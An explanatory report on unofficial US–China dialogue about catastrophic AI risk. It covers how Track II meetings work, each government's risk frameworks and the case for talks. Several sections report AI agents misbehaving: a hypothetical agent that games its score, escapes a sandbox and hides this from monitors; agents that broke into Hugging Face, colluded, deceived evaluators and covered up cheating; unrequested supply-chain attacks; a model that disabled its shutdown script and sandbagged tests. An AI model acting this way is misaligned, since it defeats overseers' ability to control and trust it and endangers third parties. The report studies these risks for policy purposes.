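# Track II diplomacy between the United States and China on advanced AI risk

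## What Track II and Track 1.5 diplomacy are

Track II diplomacy is unofficial contact between private citizens or groups from rival countries, who speak only for themselves. Scholars, scientists and retired officials meet, usually in private and more than once, to discuss a problem that divides their governments or threatens both. Since 2019, Americans and Chinese have held such meetings about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, existing or expected. They discuss the harm these systems might cause through accidents or misuse.

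Track I is official diplomacy between governments, such as US Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing in June 2023. Track 1.5 falls between Track I and Track II, and covers unofficial meetings where some serving officials take part in a personal capacity alongside non-officials. In June 2013, for instance, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took a delegation to Beijing that included a former national security adviser, a former chief of naval operations and a group of Pentagon and State Department officials. USIP (2013) described the talks as Track 1.5. The track numbers indicate who takes part and in what role, not how important the meeting is. A Track I meeting can be just as secret as a Track II one.

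### The original definition

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, came up with the name "Track Two" in 1980 at a week-long meeting on US–Soviet relations at the Esalen Institute in California. The Carter administration had halted cultural and educational exchanges with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan, and most of the forty or so people at Esalen worried about losing informal contact while each country had nuclear missiles pointed at the other. Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that when the organisers asked why people had come, he answered that his own job was "Track One diplomacy" and theirs was "Track Two". The term first appeared in print in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article he wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson.

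Montville defined Track II diplomacy as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise people and resources "in ways that might help resolve the conflict". Peter Jones, a University of Ottawa scholar who also runs such dialogues, quotes this definition in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) and dates it to 1981, which seems slightly off. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville quotes a much looser sentence from the 1981 article, about "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is open-minded and often altruistic, and says he gave a more detailed definition in 1987. The wording Jones quotes is almost identical to a passage in a chapter Montville wrote for a State Department volume.

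The fuller definition has three main elements. The contact is unofficial, so no participant represents a state. The participants belong to groups or nations that are adversaries. They also want to influence the conflict between those groups or nations, which distinguishes a Track II meeting from a friendly visit.

Advanced AI fits the last element a little awkwardly, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control is not a dispute that Washington and Beijing could settle. Jones notes that some Track II work, such as dialogue on regional security, does not aim to resolve a conflict. For AI, it is probably best to read the element as an aim of influencing how two rival governments handle a shared danger. Some definitions leave out the rivalry too. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on what US–China dialogues can safely discuss, defines Track II as non-governmental,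 informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. This definition is adequate in a brief about two rivals, but taken literally it would also cover contact with no political purpose, such as a chess tournament.

Specialists also disagree about the word "diplomacy". Jones thinks Montville's choice of it was unfortunate, because only people who officially represent a country are diplomats and the word can mislead outsiders about what the participants are doing. Christiansen (2019) studied two long-running series of unofficial meetings, the Pugwash Conferences and the Ottawa Dialogue, and reached nearly the opposite view, that the participants' work has a fundamentally diplomatic purpose. Both can be right, because Jones is talking about the participants' lack of official authority and Christiansen about their aims.

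### A meeting from start to finish

Track II processes vary, but many follow a pattern from the mid-1960s, when John Burton, a former Australian diplomat at University College London, designed a new kind of meeting to address a boundary conflict between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, calls Burton's "problem-solving workshop" the classic model. The hypothetical example below shows how such a workshop might run on the subject of testing AI models before release.

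A dialogue begins with a convenor, which specialists call the "third party". The convenor is usually a think tank or university and is in theory impartial, but in US–China talks it often comes from one of the two countries. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a September 2026 NPR report published by KPBS, names two American convenors, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, each of which runs several dialogues.

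The convenor then needs a fairly small amount of money for flights and other meeting costs. Foundations have traditionally paid, along with some governments, including the Scandinavian ones and the United States. In his Global Brief essay *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Jones argues that a convenor must turn down money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying, because a convenor who acts as somebody's agent soon gets a reputation for it and cannot continue.

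Organizers then decide whom to invite. George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, writes in his foreword to Jones's book that participants should be people "to whom others will listen when they come home". These are often retired senior officials, who know how a ministry works and no longer have to defend its line. The choice involves a tradeoff that practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected participants can get an idea heard in government but tend to think like one another and like the government, while independent participants may have fresher ideas that no official will read. Jones sees no solution to this, but says the talks need to be kept from becoming an exchange of official positions.

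Dialogues on AI involve a somewhat different mix of participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), a manual for organisers, describes a meeting mainly of people with a technical background in AI. It also suggests inviting some participants from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. If the dialogue recurs, the convenor has to decide how many participants to replace each time, because new people widen the range of contacts but repeated meetings among the same people build trust.

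The venue should be politically neutral and easy for both sides to reach. Guest and colleagues mention Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. They also recommend translators and a glossary of AI safety terms, arguing that experts have already started to cooperate when they work out together what a term means in both languages.

At the opening session the convenor announces the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it. Under the Rule, "participants are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker belongs to, or who else took part. This protects speakers from embarrassment but doesn't keep what they say secret, although people often think it does. An American who hears a Chinese colleague describe a testing method may repeat the method to anyone the next day, so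 long as nobody can tell where it came from. Groups that want more confidentiality can meet off the record, which Chatham House treats as the stricter option. Read literally, the Rule also covers the list of those present, so a dialogue that publishes names has in effect agreed on an exception. Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the organisers announce only some of the names.

A workshop differs most from official talks once the discussion starts. Two delegations negotiating over AI tests would each arrive with a position and look for what they could get in return for changing it. Workshop participants put their positions aside and work on the problem together, discussing which tests detect which dangers, what has gone wrong when developers tried them, and what each side would need to see before it believed the other's results. The facilitator supplies facts that some participants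 may not have, points out when two of them are talking past each other, and may split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. Shultz sat in on meetings of the Ottawa Dialogue, a series that Jones runs between retired Indian and Pakistani officials and experts, and found the discussions "tough, even brutal at times, but productive".

Some meetings end with a readout, a short public statement about what the group discussed or agreed. Guest and colleagues favour issuing one when the participants are willing, because it shows outsiders in each country that experts in the other are worried too. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who took part in several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't feel they have to reach a consensus that would become public.

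The last step, which specialists call "transfer", happens at home. Participants brief officials in private or send them a memo, and some write op-eds or give speeches. USIP, the institute behind the 2013 Beijing delegation, considers both Track 1.5 and Track II most successful when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Officials don't have to listen, however. Shultz admits that as Secretary of State he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a Track II initiative.

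### What Track II is not

People most often confuse Track II with back channels, which are official talks that governments conduct quietly and at arm's length. Jones writes in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, that governments send people to a back channel with instructions, whereas people in Track II have none and should never act as though they do. However, USIP notes that people often call Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues "back channel" diplomacy.

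Governments also make it hard to tell Track II dialogue from a back channel. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume them, before taking the matter back into formal channels. By Jones's test, whether this was Track II or a back channel depends on whether the Americans at the table were exploring an idea they had heard or delivering one on instruction. The Chinese participants may have had no way to know which the Americans were doing.

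Negotiators exchange commitments that bind the people they represent, while Track II participants represent nobody and so cannot make binding commitments. A Track II group can still draft a joint statement or even a model agreement, and arguing over the wording will look very much like negotiation, but the text has no force until a government adopts it. An unofficial process can also become official. A Norwegian scholar began the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians as an unofficial initiative, and they ended in 1993 as official diplomacy, with an Israeli prime minister and the Palestinian leader shaking hands at the White House.

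An ordinary scientific conference lacks the other two elements. American and Chinese researchers may debate a result there, but they come as members of a profession rather than of rival nations, and they are not trying to change what either government does. *Track-II Diplomacy*, a book by two Israeli and two Palestinian veterans of such talks, also separates Track II from academic conferences, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. It calls talks "soft" if they are meant to learn the other side's views, and "hard" if they are meant to help start official negotiations.

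Contact between companies is also distinct from Track II diplomacy. An engineer who discusses a licence or a joint product with a Chinese firm acts for an employer, and the aim is commercial. The same engineer could attend a Track II dialogue, provided that she speaks there for herself. In 1991, Louise Diamond and John McDonald divided international peacemaking into nine tracks, with separate tracks for business and research, though few people outside the field use the higher numbers.

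Lobbying can resemble the briefing that follows a Track II meeting, since in both cases a private person tries to persuade an official. But a lobbyist promotes an interest that existed beforehand, usually a client's, and can do so without an adversary taking part, while a Track II participant is supposed to bring back something that people from both sides worked out together. A participant who uses the briefing to push what his company already wanted is better described as lobbying.

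### Hard cases

Henry Kissinger's last well-known trip to Beijing does not fit the track classification. On 20 July 2023, Xi Jinping received the former Secretary of State at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, was present, and the Chinese government published an official readout, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023). The State Department said that Kissinger had come "under his own volition", according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023), though it "would not be surprised" if he briefed it afterwards. One of the South China Morning Post's sources also said that Washington had not asked him to go.

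Kissinger's visit is best described as a private citizen calling on a foreign government. The American side was unofficial and the Chinese side was official, so it was neither Track II, which needs private people on both sides, nor Track I, which needs governments on both. It was not Track 1.5 either, because Xi did not take part in a personal capacity. The BBC thought that Kissinger could act as a back channel, but by Jones's test he would have needed instructions, and the public record contains none. American officials have disliked such contacts since at least 1799, when Congress passed the Logan Act against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments over their disputes with the United States. In 2023 the complaint was about access. Kissinger also saw Li Shangfu, the defence minister, who a month earlier had declined to meet his American counterpart because of US sanctions on Li. Firstpost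 reported that John Kirby, a White House spokesman, called it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could talk to the minister when the United States could not. John Kerry, a serving envoy who was in Beijing that week, did not get a meeting with Xi, according to a CNN report that KTVZ ran.

A meeting is harder to call unofficial when a serving official attends "in a personal capacity," which means that she may go beyond her government's talking points and that nobody may treat her words as policy. One practitioner told the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded such talks, that officials join his group's dialogues as informed experts and not necessarily as representatives. But such an official still works for her government, so other participants have good reason to read a casual remark as a signal. Her presence makes the meeting Track 1.5, though usage varies. Jones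 accepts that officials sometimes join Track II processes in a private capacity, whereas USIP reserves "Track 2" for meetings with no government participation.

A retired general or former vice-minister who reports back to the government afterwards is a normal Track II participant. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, takes part in dialogues on military AI, and organizers invite people like him because officials will take their calls. But a participant whose government has told him what to say is no longer speaking only for himself. Fraser, following Jones, extends Track 1.5 to non-officials who work "under something approaching 'instructions'", and with full instructions the meeting becomes a back channel. The other side usually can't tell which of these arrangements it is dealing with.

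A scientists' meeting that admits policymakers to its last sessions changes category partway through. On the first day it may be just a conference, if the scientists are only comparing results. It becomes Track II when they discuss what their two governments should do, and Track 1.5 when serving officials join them in a personal capacity. If the officials speak for their ministries, the closing session is an official meeting with scientists present. Because both the purpose of the discussion and the status of the participants can change between sessions, it makes sense to classify each session separately. The Chatham House Rule can also cover individual sessions, since its text applies to a meeting "or part thereof".

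In AI, the most common borderline case is a researcher at a state-funded Chinese institute. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which they call a quasi-government organisation. The central and municipal governments fund it, and in 2023 it was also among the leading developers of frontier models. Funding alone can't settle whether someone who works there is a private citizen, because many American academics depend on federal grants. A better test is whether he can disagree with his government at the meeting and keep his job. Montville thought that North Koreans in such talks could never count as unofficial. Guest and colleagues are less categorical about China. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans, but see no reason to exclude them, and point out that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences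 were in a similar position. On that view the meeting is still Track II, but the ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say and will affect how others interpret it.

### The two countries

The United States and China are among the leaders in AI development, so most of the systems that worry people are likely to come from one of them. They also distrust each other enough that Guest and colleagues doubt cooperation on safety would emerge by default. NPR reported that in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models (training new models on the outputs of existing ones) and threatened sanctions.

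The other standing grievance is over U.S. restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run the most capable models. Beijing calls the restrictions part of a "Cold War playbook" for holding Chinese AI down. Beran, who is about to take over the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told NPR that each side fears the other will use AI as a cudgel, and that this fear makes AI one of the hardest subjects for them to discuss.

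## Why both countries see a risk of catastrophic AI accidents and misuse

People who worry about advanced AI usually have accidents or misuse in mind. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, including those caused by a system that has escaped human control, while misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Making a system more obedient lowers the risk of accidents but does little against misuse, because the system would also obey an attacker. To reduce misuse, developers and governments have to limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

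### How an accident could happen

One pathway to a catastrophic accident begins with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. A developer gives the agent a legitimate goal, such as a high score on a test, and confines it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agent finds that breaking a rule will earn a higher score than doing the task properly. A flaw or a careless setting lets it out of the sandbox, and it takes access and computing power that nobody granted. It may also hide what it has done, so the people monitoring it have no reason to step in. By then it is operating on other people's computers, perhaps alongside hundreds of copies of itself. The accident becomes a disaster if those computers run a power grid or a hospital network and the developer can't shut the agents down quickly.

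Nobody in this scenario wants to hurt anyone, and the agent need not be hostile to people. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main cybersecurity standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), describes much the same sequence. It warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may overstep its rules, form a plan to attack a computer system and carry it out by itself. In severe cases, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

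### How an attacker could use a model

A misuse catastrophe starts with a person or group that wants to do damage. They get a capable model by opening an account, stealing the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), or downloading weights its developer has published. They get around the safeguards that would make the model refuse, then ask it in ordinary language to look for flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. If the model finds a flaw before the software's maker does, every user is exposed until the maker releases a fix and people install it. The attack becomes catastrophic when it hits many essential services faster than their operators can recover.

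Defenders can run the same search, so the outcome depends largely on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the fix is deployed. But TC260 expects AI to undermine defences that rely on fixed rules and known attack patterns, and adds that uneven AI development between countries could upset the balance of security.

Biological weapons are the other misuse that experts in both countries raise most often. A model might help someone with little training make or modify a pathogen. AI Safety in China (2026), a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks along with loss of control.

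### Why the harm can cross borders

American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so a flaw in a common operating system exposes clinics in both countries. An AI agent with internet access can reach computers in either country. Published model weights cross borders even more easily. Once people have downloaded copies, the original developer can do little to control or withdraw them, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026. A pathogen can also spread from one country to the other without anyone's help.

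A less obvious danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how this might happen. An AI system in one country gives a false warning or takes a hostile action online that nobody ordered. The other government sees only the effects and has little time or information to tell a malfunction from a deliberate strike. Because it already distrusts its rival, it assumes the worst and retaliates. The original failure could be quite small, with most of the harm coming from the response.

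### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, these risks were mostly conjecture. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it later published an account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

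METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its separate investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

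The breach closely followed the first steps of the accident pathway at one of the world's best-resourced AI developers, though it was not a catastrophe. It also supports Xiao's worry about misreading. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Had the target been a Chinese ministry, officials there would have had to decide how to respond to an apparent American cyberattack before OpenAI knew it was involved.

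Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 21 September a United Nations scientific panel on AI devoted part of its first thematic brief to the breach, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report from the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电. The broadcaster reported that the agents had also deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating.

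Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, suggest that the July breach was not an isolated event. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, before its release and with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will then install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets lay outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, so the results don't show how often the public version would do the same on real networks. Still, the increase from one model to the next suggests that newer models can do more damage when they overstep.

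Chinese models have caused similar problems. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got past a sandbox's controls at the same British institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

### What the two governments have put in writing

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in 2023. Its central passage, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), covers both misuse and accidents: "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories also agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". The declaration remains the clearest text on these dangers that both countries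 have signed, though it contains no specific obligations.

In 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party resolved at its third plenary session to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The resolution matters because it came from the top of the political system, but it is vague. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, could not tell whether the Party meant a new institution or more work for existing ones. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the commitment may be broader than the English translation suggests.

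TC260's framework, which has had three editions in three years, contains the technical detail. In the first edition, from September 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in China about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

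TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped to draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), a notice on the state news agency's website. The new edition cites things that models have reportedly already done, whereas the 2024 edition described what might happen in the future. A box in the text describes a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or disguised what they had done. The last example is a model that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems to improve its score. TC260 names no company, but this example fits the Hugging Face breach.

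TC260 also says in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones and each generation speeds up the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Elsewhere it proposes work on commonly agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks.

The framework is voluntary guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He said the new edition pays attention to agents because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, and officials have started drafting a mandatory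 national standard for agent safety.

American policy has changed more abruptly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for tests of whether AI could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

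Trump's main text on these risks is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The National Security Agency is to use a classified test to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also directly addresses the race between attackers and defenders by setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Participation is voluntary, and one clause specifies that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

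The order contains nothing about an AI system escaping control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. But a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days after the order requires the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

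### Two studies that compare the countries

Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements about the most extreme risks. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They searched similarly for the United States, focusing on policymakers and congressional testimony. In both countries they favoured officials, senior academics and experts at leading AI companies.

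Experts in both countries worry about AGI, about AI systems that escape human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said that it might have been best never to discover uranium. In a 2024 standard, TC260 told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. In the United States, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate that highly autonomous systems could "simply make catastrophic mistakes". Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

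Wasil and Durgin's method can show that some influential people in both countries hold such views, but not how common the views are. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so a scientist who dismisses those risks would not appear in their results. They also say that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Yoshua Bengio, one of the main people cited for the American side, works in Montreal.

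Siddiqui and colleagues worked more systematically and asked a broader question. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports that accompanied new models. They read each one in its original language and extracted 430 passages, which they sorted by type of risk and by proposed remedy. Two of them then separately rated the overlap between the countries' views on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any disagreements.

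Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality. Both countries want AI systems to be reliable and want users to know what they are dealing with. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophe, was moderate overall but varied a lot by risk. There was fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some on cyberattacks. Both sides also worried about the theft of model weights. The Americans were much more concerned than the Chinese about persuasion by AI and about systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, although Siddiqui and colleagues found some evidence of Chinese concern about such systems too.

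That last finding is now out of date. The TC260 framework is new, and the state think tank China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released a safety benchmark in February 2026. AI Safety in China reports that the benchmark includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Chinese technical report from the same month, covers tests for deception and self-replication, including scenarios where a model tries to escape.

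The American half of the study is also dated, since much of it rests on the executive order that Trump later revoked. A comparison today using only government texts might well show China to be more explicitly worried than the United States about losing control of AI.

### What scientists and company heads say now

In the United States, the loudest warnings come from the companies building the technology. Amodei argued in September 2026 that developers may have to pace their work if models outstrip safeguards, and proposed putting independent evaluators in AI laboratories. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said AI progress "should be slower". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had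 called in July for "urgent action" on the risks of approaching AGI.

Prominent Chinese figures tend to use milder language. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed AGI in public, emphasizing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned more bluntly at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. At the same conference a year later, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

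Some Chinese scholars who advise on relations with Washington now list the same dangers as their American counterparts. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao named AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

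### Where the two views part

The two countries differ over framing more than Tse's remark might suggest, because the Chinese government counts threats to political order among the risks of AI. The 2024 TC260 standard that warned of self-copying models also treated content that undermines "core Socialist values" as a main security risk, and told companies to suspend users who kept asking for illegal or "unhealthy" material. When CAICT first tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, it classified the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Its test was closer to checking for forbidden content, whereas an American evaluator would check whether the model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search does. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree that models need testing for chemical risks while having different tests in mind.

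Technological self-reliance is a second source of disagreement. TC260 lists among AI's inherent safety risks the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips and software, by which it obviously means mainly the United States. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary on the framework, contrasts the American fear that technology will escape human control with China's fear that it will escape the order of state and society, with American export controls as one of the causes.

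This matters because some Americans regard the same controls as part of AI safety. Amodei paired his call for pacing with proposals to block chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights and restrict distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such package by its effect on the technology race as well as its safety benefits. That seems reasonable, since preserving the American lead is one of Amodei's stated aims.

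Each government also treats the other's AI as a hazard. Trump's order promises to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Both fears concern cyber risk, the area where the two governments' concerns overlap most, but neither Trump nor Chen describes a shared problem. Cooperation is easier to imagine against criminals and terrorists, or against AI agents that nobody controls.

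### Whether the stated concern is real

A sceptic could doubt that these documents reflect what either government cares about. For China, the best evidence for this doubt is an earlier CAICT report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, the report gave loss of control over AGI "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, and AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that it mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

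Chinese reactions to the Hugging Face breach were mixed in the same way. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* notes that a state-directed outlet covered the breach prominently and in strong terms but mentioned no policy response. ChinaTalk guesses that AI cyber threats are "not yet" a top priority for decision makers. One Chinese cybersecurity think tank concluded from the breach that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. Meanwhile, Beijing has spent 2026 pushing companies to put AI into every industry.

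American behaviour raises similar doubts. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order, then abruptly postponed it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The signed version allows 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A government that feared catastrophe above all would probably not have cut its own inspection time by two-thirds or made participation voluntary.

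The most useful evidence that the two governments take these risks seriously would be restrictions they were willing to impose on their own companies. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules for generative AI. This shows that Beijing can delay products, though the rules covered services offered to the public, including their content, and had little to do with AI agents escaping human control. A more relevant example comes from the United States, where the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a strong step for an administration that says it will not stifle innovation.

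Both governments therefore seem concerned about cyber risk. The evidence that they are concerned about loss of control is weaker. Chinese officials have written about it at length but have so far placed few binding requirements on companies, and the American warnings come mostly from company heads and scientists who do not make policy. But a government can rank a danger low because it seems distant without dismissing it, and CAICT recommended that China keep monitoring this one. Xiao says both governments also face an "expertise-authority gap", because companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about these risks, while officials have the power to act on it.

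## The argument that informal talks reduce the risk

The case for Track II talks on AI rests on five premises:

1. Neither country can protect itself from AI accidents and misuse by acting alone.
2. How careful each country is depends partly on what it believes about the other.
3. Official talks are too rare, too scripted or too politicised to correct those beliefs.
4. Unofficial talks can correct them, and can also produce new ideas.
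5. The results reach people who make decisions.

If all five steps hold, talks make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. The talks would be worthwhile even if the steps held only partly, because a dialogue costs little more than flights and hotel rooms, and even a small reduction in a very large risk would justify that. But if one step fails completely, the talks do much less good. If no official listens to the participants, for example, the talks have probably changed only the participants' minds.

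### Whether one country can protect itself

A country can do a good deal alone to reduce the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, which could have contained them better without help from Beijing. But neither country can make the other's developers careful on its own, and each remains exposed to the other's mistakes because software flaws, escaped agents and pathogens cross borders.

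Some Americans answer that the United States can protect itself by winning the race to build advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe and criticise this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. Its proponents assume that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and conclude that the United States must build it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

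Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that ASI would give its builder a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing reckless. If ASI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. China could keep pace by stealing the work if its spies got into the project, and shutting them out would make an attack look more attractive. A system able to overpower any army could also overpower its makers, who would have little time to work out how to control it because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability.

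This is a good reply to someone who expects one sudden, decisive win. It has less force against the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say need not involve a race to ASI. But people with that aim can still want talks. Sullivan, who worked to keep American AI ahead as Joe Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense.

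### A two-player example

A numerical example illustrates the premise that caution depends on beliefs. Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. The table shows what a country gets from each outcome, and higher numbers are better.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Being careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Rushing** | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best if both are careful in developing AI, and worst if it alone is careful, because it then falls behind and still suffers from its rival's accidents.

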